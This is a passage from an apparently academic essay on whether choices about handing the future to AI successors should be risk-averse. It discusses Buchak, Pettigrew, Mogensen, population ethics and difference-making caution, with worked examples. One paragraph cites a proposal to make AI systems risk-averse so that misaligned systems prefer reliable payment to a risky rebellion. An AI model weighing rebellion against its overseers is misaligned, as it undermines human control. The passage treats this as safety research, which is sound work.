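Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that we should defer to other people's attitudes to risk. If a person's attitude is just an idiosyncratic judgement about how to pursue goals under uncertainty, and doesn't reflect what is best for that person, someone trying to help has little reason to adopt it. They make an exception for legal proxies and elected representatives. An elected government deciding about succession might therefore owe deference to its own citizens, but not to foreigners or digital minds, whom it doesn't represent. The head of an AI company wouldn't represent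 any of these groups, and so might not owe deference to any of them.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suspect that most people would agree with Pettigrew about the hikers, but they have a simpler explanation, which is that the leader should avoid a significant risk of harming people who haven't consented to it. They test the two explanations on other cases. Suppose a patient has agreed to a risky operation that is beneficial on average, and the surgeon doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk. Operating seems permissible, but Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid it because the patient might well be risk-averse. The simpler explanation permits it because the patient has agreed to the risk.

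This case is less of a problem for Buchak, who allows that consent might take the place of knowing someone's attitude to risk. Pettigrew could also say that agreeing to the operation is evidence of the patient's attitude, though people sometimes agree just because a doctor recommends it.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's other case is giving someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. This seems fine even if the recipient might be risk-averse, and nobody is harmed if the ticket loses. Pettigrew can agree, because he restricts his principle to choices that could cause harm. His example of a choice that couldn't is booking a holiday for oneself and a cautious friend in Bucharest, which might be good or wonderful, instead of Budapest, which is sure to be very good. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think that once the principle depends on harm, it is more natural to appeal to harm directly. They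 claim only that a duty to avoid unconsented harm explains these intuitions better, not that there is such a duty.

Under this explanation, people would still have a complaint against anyone who exposed them to a cruel AI or a human tyrant without asking. But to apply it to succession, we would need to know how large a risk has to be to count as significant, and whether a big enough benefit could justify such a risk. With a risk function, such questions at least have definite answers.

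Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also point out that we could respect everyone's attitude to risk without favouring the cautious. We could give all reasonable attitudes equal weight, or rank one option above another only if every reasonable attitude does. If reasonable attitudes range from risk neutrality to Buchak's limit, the second rule ranks succession above human control when both have a 5 per cent suffering tail. When only succession has that tail, risk-neutral people favour succession and the most cautious favour human control, so the rule ranks neither option above the other.

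### Should altruistic choices be risk-neutral?

Snowden rejects risk aversion in choices about other people's welfare. *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason …* (2015) accepts that cautious givers might spread their donations in the short term to avoid losing motivation, but otherwise treats risk aversion as unjustified for altruists. *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019) argues that choices that affect others differ importantly from choices that affect oneself, and that we should maximise expected welfare for others.

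This is most convincing for a donor who makes many small, unrelated gifts. Good and bad luck will mostly cancel out across the gifts, so even a cautious donor who considered them together would usually choose those with the highest expected benefit. Humanity has only one long-run future, so this reason doesn't apply to succession. If Snowden's view is right even for choices that nobody can repeat, succession is better in all three earlier comparisons, because it had the higher expected utility in each.

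Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that we may sometimes choose a riskier option for someone even when it has a lower expected utility. The choice needs a justification that the person could accept however the gamble turned out. Hecht thinks such a justification is easier to find when all the options are bad. If both human control and succession were likely to be dreadful, this reasoning might justify choosing the one with the better chance of flourishing, even if its expected utility were lower.

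### Adding up welfare before or after judging the risk

Even if everyone affected has the same risk function and we use it, we still have to decide what to apply it to. We could add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then apply the risk function to the totals, as Pettigrew's model does. Or we could calculate the REU of each person's own prospects and then add up the results.

These methods can give different answers even when everyone has the same attitude to risk. Suppose a million birdwatchers like Sheila, all with r(x) = x², each choose between 49 certain species and an even chance of 100 or none. Each values the gamble at 25 and so prefers the 49 species. But if the gambles are independent, total sightings are almost certain to be within 200,000 of 50 million, which is better than a certain 49 million. Someone who added up the sightings before applying the risk weighting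 would therefore make all of them gamble.

If all the gambles depended on the same migration, the total would be either 100 million or nothing. Both methods would then value the gambles together at 25 million and reject them. The methods also give the same result for a future in which everybody flourishes or suffers together, provided the same people exist in every outcome. They can give different results only when some people do well in outcomes where others do badly.

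Mogensen isolates the disagreement with a lottery for two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who have equal wealth, get the same welfare from money and share a convex risk function. The prizes come from the Allais choices. The last column uses the same illustrative values as before (0 for nothing, 1 for a million dollars and 2 for five million) and r(x) = x².

| Gamble | Person | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | REU for that person |
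|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | $0 | 0.9901 |
| E | Beom-seok | $0 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.0121 |
| F | Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| F | Beom-seok | $0 | $5 million | $0 | 0.02 |

Both people prefer F, because it guarantees Afryea a million and gives Beom-seok, who will probably get nothing either way, a chance of the larger prize. But whichever ticket comes up, E and F pay out the same two prizes and differ only in who gets which. The two people's combined welfare is 1 on the first 89 tickets, 3 on the next ten and 1 on the last. If we add up their welfare on each ticket and then calculate REU, E and F both come to 1.02. If we calculate each person's REU first and then add, F comes to 1.02 and E to only 1.0022.

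Mogensen argues that respect for other people's attitudes to risk requires us to start with each person's prospects. Buchak's principle was meant to avoid imposing risks that people wouldn't take for themselves, and both people would choose F for themselves. He compares ignoring what they would choose to paternalism. Someone who acts for another person's sake but substitutes her own judgement about risk for his fails to treat his will as authoritative. This may be even harder to justify if she doesn't think her judgement is better than his.

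But a consequentialist, who judges actions only by how good their outcomes are, can't strictly prefer F, because the two gambles lead to equally good outcomes whichever ticket comes up. The outcomes are equally good because it doesn't matter morally which of the two people gets which prize. The same conclusion follows on any measure of outcomes that ignores who gets what, not only total welfare.

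Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use a similar lottery to question whether the two people's preference should matter. If a policymaker made a third person worse off to provide F instead of E, it is hard to see how she could justify this to that person, since the pattern of benefits would be the same either way. They conclude that people's preferences about risk probably don't reflect their best interests, at least if Buchak's theory is the right account of rational preferences. That would remove one of the main reasons for deferring to those preferences.

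### Does the choice itself have to be justified?

Pettigrew had already considered cases in which his method overrides what everyone wants. In his example, Ann is risk-neutral and Bob is slightly risk-averse, with r(x) = x¹·⁴. One of them will face a gamble with equal chances of gaining 12 and losing 8. In the first option, Ann takes the gamble and Bob gets 0. In the second, Bob takes it and Ann gets 1.

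Ann and Bob both prefer the option in which Ann gambles. Ann values that option at 2 and the alternative, in which Bob gambles, at 1. Bob values them at 0 and −0.42 respectively. Yet their combined welfare is higher by 1 if Bob gambles, whichever way the coin lands. Pettigrew replies that any plausible decision theory would choose a guaranteed improvement in the total, so this conflict between preferences and total welfare is no special problem for REU. He blames the conflict on letting people differ in their attitudes to risk. But it can also arise when people have the same attitude, as Afryea and Beom-seok do in Mogensen's lottery.

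Mogensen objects that a principle based on respect for people's attitudes to risk can't permit overriding a unanimous preference in a case like this one. He doesn't claim that overriding such a preference is always wrong, since that would assume that consequentialism is false. Pettigrew wants total utilitarians to accept the principle, but they can't accept what it implies.

In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper, Pettigrew argues that utilitarianism specifies which ends to pursue but leaves some of the means open. Suppose a gamble pays 5 if the stock market rises and 0 if it doesn't, and the alternative is a certain 2. Asa and Bea are both rational and have the same evidence, but Asa thinks a rise is 50 per cent likely and Bea thinks it is 25 per cent likely. The gamble has the higher expected value on Asa's probability but not on Bea's, and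 utilitarianism doesn't settle which probability to use when choosing for them. We could look for a probability that we can justify to both of them, and this wouldn't change our view of which outcomes are good. Pettigrew thinks we can choose a risk function in the same way.

On this view, we have to justify the risk function to the people affected, but not the choice we make with it. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a gamble gives 5 to either Asa or Bea and nothing to the other, while the safe option gives each of them 2. Both are risk-averse and prefer the safe option, but Pettigrew would choose the gamble because it is certain to produce a total of 5 instead of 4. If they complained, he would answer that they were considering a different decision problem, since each looked only at what she would get and he looked at the total.

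A struggle between humans and digital minds could have this structure. If each side had an even chance of dominating the other, both might prefer a compromise, even if the winner would gain more than the two sides could share. A chooser who applied the two sides' risk function to total welfare would let them fight, and it would be strange to call that caution on their behalf.

Mogensen replies that if no reasonable risk function is a better means to good outcomes than any other, someone who cares only about good outcomes has no reason to single one out. A duty to use the affected people's risk function must therefore come from something else, presumably respect for them, and Mogensen argues that such respect would surely also favour F. Someone who chose E could tell Afryea and Beom-seok that it maximised the REU of their total welfare, but F did too, and both gambles would have done so under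 any risk function, so this defence doesn't reflect how the two of them feel about risk.

Pettigrew could choose F to break the tie, because E and F are equally good in total. But if E paid Beom-seok one extra dollar on every ticket, E would always be better in total, and both people would still prefer F. Pettigrew would then have to choose E and tell them that he had taken their attitude to risk into account.

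Mogensen's objection doesn't apply to impartial risk aversion. A consequentialist who is cautious about the world's total value can still add up the value in each outcome before accounting for risk, because she doesn't claim to be cautious for anyone else's sake. But she can't require less cautious people to share her caution on the grounds that future generations would want it. Someone who rejects consequentialism can argue on those grounds, but has to start from each person's own prospects, which is difficult when the choice also affects whether that person will ever exist.

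## Can we take risks on behalf of people and minds who may never exist?

Almost nobody who would live in a far future run by AI would also live in one run by humans. Succession would create AI successors and any other minds they made, while human control would lead to generations of people who would otherwise never be born. Either future could also turn out empty, so choosing one doesn't guarantee that its inhabitants will exist.

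Mogensen argues that the possibility of never existing defeats risk aversion on behalf of others. To calculate an option's REU for someone, we need to know how well she does in each possible outcome. Suppose a possible future person has a 50 per cent chance of a life worth 80, a 10 per cent chance of a life worth −50 and a 40 per cent chance of never existing. If she never exists, she has no level of welfare, so we can't rank that outcome against the other two or say how much better or worse it is for her. Her REU is therefore undefined, and so is any total that includes it.

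Here, a person exists in an outcome if she is alive at some time in it. Someone alive today exists in every outcome, including those in which an AI kills her next year, so her prospects are well defined.

Expected welfare has the same gap, but a risk-neutral chooser can avoid it by adding up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then averaging the totals. When the same people exist in every outcome, this gives the same answer as starting with each person's prospects, so nobody's attitude to risk is a reason to object. For a cautious chooser, the two methods can give different answers, as they did for Afryea and Beom-seok. On Mogensen's view, she therefore can't switch to totals without giving up her reason for deferring to people's attitudes to risk.

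The problem also affects much nearer futures. Buchak's climate example gave each future person a value in four cases, with or without limits on emissions and with or without severe warming. That makes sense only if the same people would be born in all four cases, which is very unlikely over two centuries.

### Counting only people who are certain to exist

We could avoid this problem by applying the principle only to people who will exist whatever happens. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a form of contractualism, the view that we should act on principles we can justify to each person. But he thought contractualism covered only part of morality. Effects on people who may never exist could belong to another, more impersonal part.

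Contractualists may need such a division even without uncertainty. Suppose a policy leads to a future population whose lives are worth living but much worse than those of the different people who would otherwise have been born. Nobody in the worse-off population can complain that the policy harmed them, since they wouldn't have existed without it, and the better-off people never exist to complain. This is Parfit's non-identity problem. If the policy is still wrong, it can't be because we owed a particular person something else.

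Mogensen finds this way out perfectly reasonable, but it makes other people's attitudes to risk nearly irrelevant to the long-run future. If people live 100 years on average, Pettigrew's flourishing future contains about 10¹⁷ people, fewer than one in ten million of whom are alive today.

In *Risking Future Generations*, Kumar (2018) defends a more demanding view, on which a policy that puts future generations at risk can wrong the people in them. He also objects to treating our reasons to protect them as merely impersonal. Mogensen reads Kumar as arguing that obligations to particular people normally take priority over other reasons, but that the interests of people alive now shouldn't have absolute priority over those of everyone later. Mogensen replies that we may be wrong about how much priority such obligations have.

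Kumar's view is most convincing for a future full of suffering. We couldn't tell its inhabitants that they should be glad to exist, so the non-identity problem doesn't answer their complaint. But they would be complaining that we created miserable lives, and they could do so whatever their own attitude to risk. Their complaint doesn't settle which risk function we should use, or how to weigh a small chance of such a complaint against a large chance of flourishing.

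### Giving non-existence a welfare of zero

We could fill the gap by assigning people a welfare of zero in outcomes where they never exist. Several philosophers have defended this, but Mogensen doesn't find it credible. People who don't exist have no height or weight, and he sees no more reason to assign them a level of welfare than to assign logic a temperature.

Even if we accept that nonexistence has a value of zero, the results are strange. Suppose a future is certain to contain a million people with lives worth 100 each, drawn at random from a billion possible people. Their total welfare will be 100 million whoever they turn out to be. But each possible person has only a 0.1 per cent chance of existing, so with r(x) = x² her prospects are worth 0.001² × 100 = 0.0001. Adding these up for all billion people gives only 100,000, a thousandth of the welfare this future is certain to contain.

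The contribution of bad lives to the sum doesn't shrink in this way. If everyone's life were worth −100 instead, the sum would be about −200 million, twice as bad as the true total. If one person in a thousand had a life worth −100 and the other 999 had lives worth 100, the sum would be about −100,000. This method would therefore rank a future in which 99.9 per cent of people flourish below an empty one, even though the number who will flourish is certain.

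But the method treats uncertainty about who will exist as if it were a risk to each possible person. Possible people outnumber those who will live by far more than a thousand to one, so good lives would count for almost nothing. A cautious chooser who used this method would favour extinction even if she were certain that the future would be wonderful for nearly everyone in it.

### Judging each life on the assumption that it happens

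We could also ask how good a person's prospects would be if she did exist, and account separately for the chance that she won't. Mogensen considers a version of this that groups outcomes by who exists in them. For each possible population, we assume that it exists, calculate each member's REU and add up the results. We then apply the REU formula again, to these totals and the probabilities of the populations.

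He tests this on an example from Timothy Luke Williamson with three equally likely states of the world. Everyone has r(x) = x², and the two gambles differ only in what happens to Csaba in the third state.

| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea, under G or H | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok, under G or H | Never exists | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, under G | 0 | 0 | Never exists |
| Csaba, under H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

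Gamble H is the same as G except that it adds a life worth living, so it is hard to see how H could be worse.

Under G, each state has a different population, so once we assume that a particular population exists, we know which state we are in and how everyone fares. The three populations are worth 4, 10 and 10, so G is worth 4 + (⅔)² × 6 = 6.67.

Under H, the second and third states have the same population. If that population exists, Afryea has an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 2.5 to her. Beom-seok's prospects are also worth 2.5, and Csaba's are worth 0.25. The population is therefore worth 5.25, and H is worth only 4 + (⅔)² × 1.25 = 4.56.

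Adding a good life has made the gamble look much worse. Under G, we can work out from who exists whether Afryea or Beom-seok gets the 10, so the method assigns no risk to either of them. Once Csaba's life is added, we can no longer work this out, and the method discounts for a risk that was already present in G.

The underlying mistake is to apply REU to an event as if it were a state. A state settles everything the chooser cares about, but the existence of a population leaves open how well its members do. Expected utility lets us replace a group of states with their average, so G is worth 8 and H is worth 8.33 whether or not we group the states. REU gives different answers depending on the grouping.

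If we instead apply REU to the total welfare in each state, H is worth 6.78 and G 6.67, which is the right order. But then we are being cautious about the total, regardless of who gets it. One could try to defend the original ranking by saying that Csaba's small share makes the third state more unequal, but Mogensen answers that this would be an impersonal objection to inequality and would not justify the choice to each person.

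The example rules out one natural way of judging lives conditionally, but there may be others that it doesn't rule out. Mogensen says only that he knows of no principle that respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it isn't.

### Two children with different attitudes to risk

Pettigrew's method avoids undefined prospects because it adds up the welfare in each outcome and takes only a risk function from the people affected. But applying it still requires knowing who those people are, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that who is affected can depend on the choice itself.

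In their first case, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy life or a very unhappy one, and would grow up timid. The later child would certainly have a satisfied life, and would grow up bold. Suppose the three lives are worth 100, −100 and 10, and that the timid child has r(x) = x² and the bold one r(x) = √x.

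| Option | Value by the timid child's attitude | Value by the bold child's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Child in her twenties | −50 | 41.4 |
| Child in her thirties | 10 | 10 |

If she has the timid child, that child's attitude implies that she should have waited. If she waits, the bold child's attitude implies that she should have had a child earlier. Whichever child she has, the principle implies that she should have had the other, so it can't guide her. It also implies that she was wrong to have a child who is certain to be satisfied, just because that child likes risk.

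A similar puzzle arises for anyone whose choices will change their own tastes. The philosopher Krister Bykvist proposes judging a life only by the desires a person would have if they led it. Here, that means valuing the first option by the timid child's attitude and the second by the bold child's. The first option then scores −50 and the second 10, so she should wait, which seems right.

The second case shows the problem with this solution. The child now has an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life wherever the family lives, but will grow up timid in a quiet suburb and bold in the hectic city centre. The suburb is also slightly more pleasant, adding, say, 5 points to the child's welfare in either outcome. The suburb is worth −45 by the timid child's attitude to risk, and the city is worth 41.4 by the bold child's. The parent therefore has to choose the city, even though it gives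 the child the same chances of slightly worse lives. With these numbers, the suburb would have to be more than 91 points better in both outcomes for the parent to choose it under this rule.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that under this solution the parent uses one risk function for the suburb and another for the city, but Buchak's theory requires a rational chooser to use the same one for every option.

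Pettigrew suggested falling back on caution if every possible population would be risk-averse overall. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition holds, and point out that the puzzles return if some populations are more cautious than others. For example, suppose two possible children are both cautious, one with r(x) = x² and the other with r(x) = x¹·⁵. An even chance of a life worth 100 or 0 is worth 25 to the first and 35 to the second. If the alternative is a certain life worth 30, the first would prefer the certain life and the second would prefer the gamble.

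Buchak's default does better here because it gives the parent one cautious standard for both options. But it applies only when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, and the makers of an AI may know a good deal about its attitude because they chose it.

### Successors whose makers choose their attitude to risk

AI systems already differ in how they respond to risk. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 language models from six developers with surveys, choices between lotteries, and risky dilemmas written by people. A model's survey answers predicted how risky its advice on the dilemmas was, but its lottery choices didn't. This makes it harder to defer to an AI's risk function, because lotteries are the usual way to measure one. People's lottery choices also poorly predicted the advice they preferred.

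Developers can also partly set these attitudes. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a cautious character and trained four models to behave as if they had been given such a description. The two Gemma models became about as cautious as models that were actually given the description, while the two Qwen models changed much less. One Gemma model became too cautious and rejected gambles that the intended character would have accepted.

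In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that lets users adjust how cautious it is about producing harmful text each time they run it. If a successor's attitude to its own life could be adjusted in the same way, deferring to that attitude would mean deferring to whoever had last changed the setting.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making AI systems value each additional resource less the more they have, so that even misaligned systems would prefer modest, reliable payment to a risky rebellion. This differs from weighting outcomes by rank. None of this work shows that today's systems have lives that can go well or badly, or that training could give them a particular attitude to their own welfare. But it makes designed attitudes much more plausible for AI successors than for children.

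Both child cases then apply to succession. Suppose a company can hand over soon to a cautious design that has an even chance of flourishing or misery, or later to a bold design that is certain to have a modest future. If the values and risk functions are the same as before, the numbers match the first case. Whichever successors the company builds, their attitude to risk implies that it should have built the others.

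The second case is more worrying, because it gives makers a way to get the answer they want. In the earlier comparison with the largest suffering tails, human control was worth −4.5 to a cautious chooser, slightly more than succession. Here is what happens if the makers can train the successors to be bold, and we judge succession by the successors' own attitude:

| Successors | Suffering-filled | Empty | Modest | Flourishing | Expected utility | REU by their own attitude |
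|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, r(x) = x² | 15% | 20% | 20% | 45% | 32 | −5.3 |
| Bold, r(x) = √x | 15% | 20% | 20% | 45% | 32 | 60.6 |
| Bold, with worse prospects | 35% | 0% | 20% | 45% | 12 | 49.1 |

Training the successors to be bold raises the value of succession by about 66 points without improving anyone's life. In the last row, every empty future has been replaced by one filled with suffering, and succession still looks far better than human control. A risk-neutral person would reject succession in that case because human control has a higher expected utility, 25. Deferring to the successors' attitude to risk lets their makers choose the standard for judging their own actions.

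Parents and societies also shape people's attitudes to risk, and we don't usually ignore an attitude because of where it came from. But parents can't choose a child's attitude precisely, and they rarely shape it to justify a gamble with the child's life. We could refuse to defer to any attitude that the chooser helped create, and use Buchak's cautious default instead. This would stop makers from exploiting the rule, but it would apply a fixed level of caution to minds that might sincerely reject it, so we could no longer claim to be following their wishes.

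### What respect for people's attitudes still covers

These problems don't arise for people alive now or for existing AI systems that matter morally. Their prospects are well defined, and today's decisions about succession can't change who they are. Deference also makes more sense for them. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* suggests that the duty to defer may be stronger when we make a choice that would ordinarily belong to the other person. Nobody gets to decide whether to come into existence, but citizens can ordinarily expect some say in who governs them.

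Suppose that keeping humans in control would give each living person a life worth 85 for certain, while a handover would give them a 90 per cent chance of a life worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of one worth 0. The handover has the higher expected utility, at 90, but someone with the risk function r(x) = x² values it at 81. If most people have this attitude to risk, officials who respect it have a reason not to hand over control, even if they are less risk-averse themselves.

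That reason disappears if the handover happens after everyone now alive has died. People alive today might still care what happens to their descendants, but the handover wouldn't risk their own lives. Respect for their attitudes can therefore support postponing a risky handover for a century or so, but it can't show that humans should stay in charge after that. Caution about the far future has to be impartial risk aversion, and a cautious chooser has to defend it without claiming that future people or AI successors would want it.

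## Should risk be measured in the world's total value or in the difference a choice makes?

Impartial risk aversion concerns the value of the whole world, but many people who call themselves cautious worry instead that their own efforts will achieve nothing or do harm. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) calls this difference-making risk aversion. Someone with this attitude compares the world with how it would have been had she done nothing, and is risk-averse about the difference in value.

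The two attitudes can lead to opposite choices. Suppose human control has a 5 per cent chance of a suffering-filled future worth −100. A donor can lower this chance to 4.9 per cent, which makes an empty future, worth 0, slightly more likely. Or she can spend the money on something certain to add a little value. The table shows how large the certain benefit must be to match the reduction in risk. Both cautious donors have r(x) = x².

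| Donor | Calculation | Equally good certain benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected utility | 0.001 × 100 | 0.1 |
| Cautious about the world's total value | (0.951² − 0.95²) × 100 | 0.19 |
| Cautious about the difference she makes | 0.001² × 100 | 0.0001 |

Caution about the world's total value nearly doubles the gift's value, because the gift makes the worst outcome less likely. Caution about making a difference divides the gift's value by a thousand, because the gift will almost certainly change nothing. If the gift lowered the risk by only one in a million, the first kind of caution would still nearly double its value, but the second would divide it by a million. So a donor who refuses to support work on suffering risks because it is "too risky" is being cautious about making a difference, not about suffering.

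### Is it a benevolent concern?

Greaves and her co-authors doubt that difference-making risk aversion can be purely benevolent, meaning that it comes only from wanting the world to be better. One of their examples depends on a fair coin. Here it is with numbers filled in:

| Option | World's value on heads | World's value on tails | Difference on heads | Difference on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
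| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Option A gives the world an even chance of being worth 10 or 20, and option B an even chance of 10 or 30. B stochastically dominates A, meaning it is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. Anyone who applies REU with a strictly increasing risk function to the world's value will therefore choose B. With r(x) = x², for example, B is worth 15 and A is worth 12.5. But someone who applies the same function to the difference she makes values A at 10 and B at only 7.5, because A is certain to help and B might not, so she chooses A even though B gives the world better prospects.

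People with this attitude can also defeat their own shared purpose. In another example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does harm equal to half a life. The risky project saves four lives or none, with equal probability, and if both of them choose it, exactly one will succeed. With r(x) = x², each values the risky project at 1 and the safe one at 1.5. Both therefore choose the safe project and together achieve the equivalent of saving three lives, when they could have been certain of saving four. Two research groups with rival theories of how AI might come to suffer, one of which had to be right, could make the same mistake if each avoided testing its own theory for fear that it was wrong.

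Rio and Renzo could avoid this by being cautious about the difference they make together, but the value of each gift would then depend on the size of the group. If fifty donors each lower the suffering tail by 0.1 percentage points, they remove it, and as a group they value this at 0.05² × 100 = 0.25. That is 0.005 per donor, fifty times the value each would give their own gift alone. Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only some people, and suspect that widening it leads back to ordinary concern for the world.

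Caution about the world's value can cause similar failures when people differ in how cautious they are. The same paper describes two people who care only about the total number of lives saved, one risk-averse and the other risk-neutral. Each does what seems best, and the result is certain to be worse than one they could have achieved together. This is awkward for Buchak, who thinks that reasonable people can have different risk functions. But this failure happens because their attitudes to risk differ, whereas Rio and Renzo fail with identical attitudes.

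None of this proves that wanting to make a difference is wrong. People may want their lives to be meaningful, and a life spent on a project that changed nothing could seem wasted. Greaves and her co-authors accept this as an explanation of the desire, but find the desire hard to defend if the meaning is supposed to come from being benevolent. The defence is weaker still for a government or an AI company deciding about succession, since the choice isn't mainly about giving its leaders meaningful lives.

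### Which future counts as doing nothing?

To measure the difference a choice makes, we need a default to compare it with. Greaves and her co-authors assume for the sake of argument that there is a clear way of doing nothing, but there may not be one in the case of AI succession. If people had firm control of AI and were considering a handover, the default would be human control. If they were gradually losing control and could keep it only by stopping AI development, the default would be succession.

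The choice of default can settle the question. Take the earlier comparison where both futures had a 5 per cent suffering tail, and suppose that how well one future would go tells us nothing about how well the other would. Here is what happens if the chooser applies r(x) = x² to the difference between them:

| Default | Alternative | REU of the difference | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Succession | −29.4 | Human control |
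| Succession | Human control | −53.4 | Succession |

The chooser keeps whichever future she calls the default. The risk of disaster that both futures share also no longer cancels out. In nearly all cases where AI would have filled the future with suffering, humans would have done better, so the handover counts as having caused a disaster. The chooser gives much less weight, or none, to the equally likely cases in which the handover prevented a disaster. If the default were a future certain to be empty, the differences would equal the futures' own values, so the REUs would be the original ones, which favoured succession.

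St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, objects that giving one option special treatment is hard to justify for someone who cares only about consequences. Such treatment can also count against almost any action. If acting and not acting are equally likely to cause a tornado, but in different circumstances, someone who measures risk by the difference she makes will give more weight to the tornado she might cause than to the one she might prevent, so she will be reluctant to change her plans.

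One of several repairs he suggests is to measure the difference in both directions and subtract. In the table, succession then beats human control by −29.4 − (−53.4) = 24, whichever is the default. But with r(x) = x², the result is always exactly twice the difference in expected utilities, so the repair removes the caution as well as the bias. St Jules uses diminishing value instead of a risk function, so the repair doesn't remove caution in every version.

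Another fix is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best and compare those with the same rank. The shared tail then cancels again. However, succession scores −0.75 when human control is the default, and human control scores −24.75 when succession is the default, so the rule still favours whichever option is the default. St Jules suggests combining sorting with a rule that doesn't favour any option, such as using each one as the default in turn.

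### What happened when Rethink Priorities compared the rules

Laura Duffy's 2023 calculations for Rethink Priorities supported reducing existential risk under Buchak's rule. They also included versions that measured risk in the difference a project makes. She modelled a riskier kind of project, which had larger expected effects but might backfire, and a more conservative kind. The effects of each lasted either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

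In one version, Duffy ranked the changes a donation could make from worst to best and applied a risk function to those changes. At the level of risk aversion she called moderate, a donor would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 5 per cent chance of saving 1,000. A power function that matches this threshold has an exponent of about 1.54. The table gives rounded results per $1,000, from figures revised in November 2023. The columns use different units, so each is best read on its own.

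| Project | Expected utility | REU of total value | REU of difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier existential-risk work, longer effects | 100,000 | 20,000 | −200,000 |
| Conservative existential-risk work, longer effects | 40,000 | 8,000 | −6,000 |
| Riskier existential-risk work, shorter effects | 1,600 | 200 | −2,000 |
| Conservative existential-risk work, shorter effects | 630 | 80 | −60 |
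| Campaigns against cages for hens | 1,300 | 1,300 | 630 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 20 | 20 | 16 |

The project with the highest value in the first two columns has the lowest value in the third. Even a donor who required only a 3 per cent chance of saving the 1,000 people would reject all the existential-risk projects.

These results depend on the assumption that a project makes a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. In another version, Duffy counted any reduction in the probability of catastrophe as a difference, and was cautious about how large that reduction would be. The conservative projects then remained valuable even with strong caution, while the riskier ones became worse than doing nothing. So the verdict on existential-risk work depends on both what counts as making a difference and how cautious the donor is.

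Duffy described the models as works in progress, and many of the inputs were guesses. The figures also estimate what donations could do in 2023. They are more useful for showing how far the rules can diverge than for deciding where to give now.

### Insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak applies her theory to charitable giving and finds that a cautious donor should value two kinds of small chance of doing great good quite differently. In her example, the world might turn out very bad (−100), neutral (0) or very good (100). A donor can make the bad outcome 1 percentage point less likely (which Buchak calls existential insurance), make the good outcome 1 percentage point more likely (an existential lottery ticket), or fund a steady improvement that adds slightly more than 1 unit if the world turns out neutral. All three options have the same expected utility.

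If the bad and good outcomes each start with a 5 per cent chance, a risk-averse donor with r(x) = x² values the insurance at 1.91, the steady improvement at 1 and the lottery ticket at 0.11. A risk-inclined donor would rank them in the opposite order. Neither donor would put the steady improvement first, so an attitude to risk can't explain why someone prefers it to both of the others. Buchak says that aversion to ambiguous probabilities could explain that preference.

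Preventing permanent tyranny or the torment of digital minds acts like insurance, because it makes the worst futures less likely. Making successors more likely to flourish, when they would otherwise have had a modest future, acts like a lottery ticket, because it raises the chance of a very good future. Preventing extinction also raises that chance, so it is partly a lottery ticket, and it is insurance only if an empty future would be the worst outcome.

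### Value that the choice cannot affect

Someone who is cautious about the world's total value has to consider the whole world, including animals that died long ago and any civilisations in distant galaxies. Under expected utility, the value elsewhere doesn't affect her choice, because its expected value is the same for every option. Under REU, it doesn't affect her choice if she knows how much there is, but if she is uncertain, it can change how she ranks the options.

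For example, suppose Sheila the birdwatcher now cares about how many species she will see in her lifetime, and doesn't know how many she will see on other trips. That number has n equally likely values, spaced more than 100 apart. With r(x) = x², the even chance of 100 species at Leighton Moss is then as good as seeing 50 − 25/n species for certain. This is 25 when n is 1, as before, 37.5 when n is 2, and 47.5 when n is 10. Once n reaches 26, it is just over 49, so she should take the gamble instead of the 49 species at Shapwick Heath.

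With r(x) = x², REU is the average value of the worse of two independent draws, because squaring the probability of reaching at least a given value gives the probability that both draws reach it. When Sheila's other trips vary a lot, they usually determine which draw is worse, so the value of the Leighton Moss trip averages out to 50.

The same formula applies to succession. In the next table, the value elsewhere in the universe has one, two or ten equally likely levels, all more than 200 apart and unrelated to what happens here. The figures leave out that value's own contribution, which is the same for every option.

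| Earlier comparison | Option | One level | Two levels | Ten levels | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail under AI only | Human control | 14.5 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 35 |
| | AI succession | 12.7 | 27.4 | 39.1 | 42 |
| Larger tails | Human control | −4.5 | 10.3 | 22.1 | 25 |
| | AI succession | −5.3 | 13.4 | 28.3 | 32 |

With only two levels, the cautious chooser switches to succession in both comparisons. She also no longer prefers a future that is certain to be empty (worth 0). Her risk function hasn't changed, but nearly all of her caution is now about things she can't control.

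### When a gamble becomes better at every level

In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Christian Tarsney proves more generally that if one option has a higher expected value than another, enough uncertainty about value elsewhere can make the first stochastically dominant. Anyone who follows REU with a strictly increasing risk function must then choose the first option, however cautious they are.

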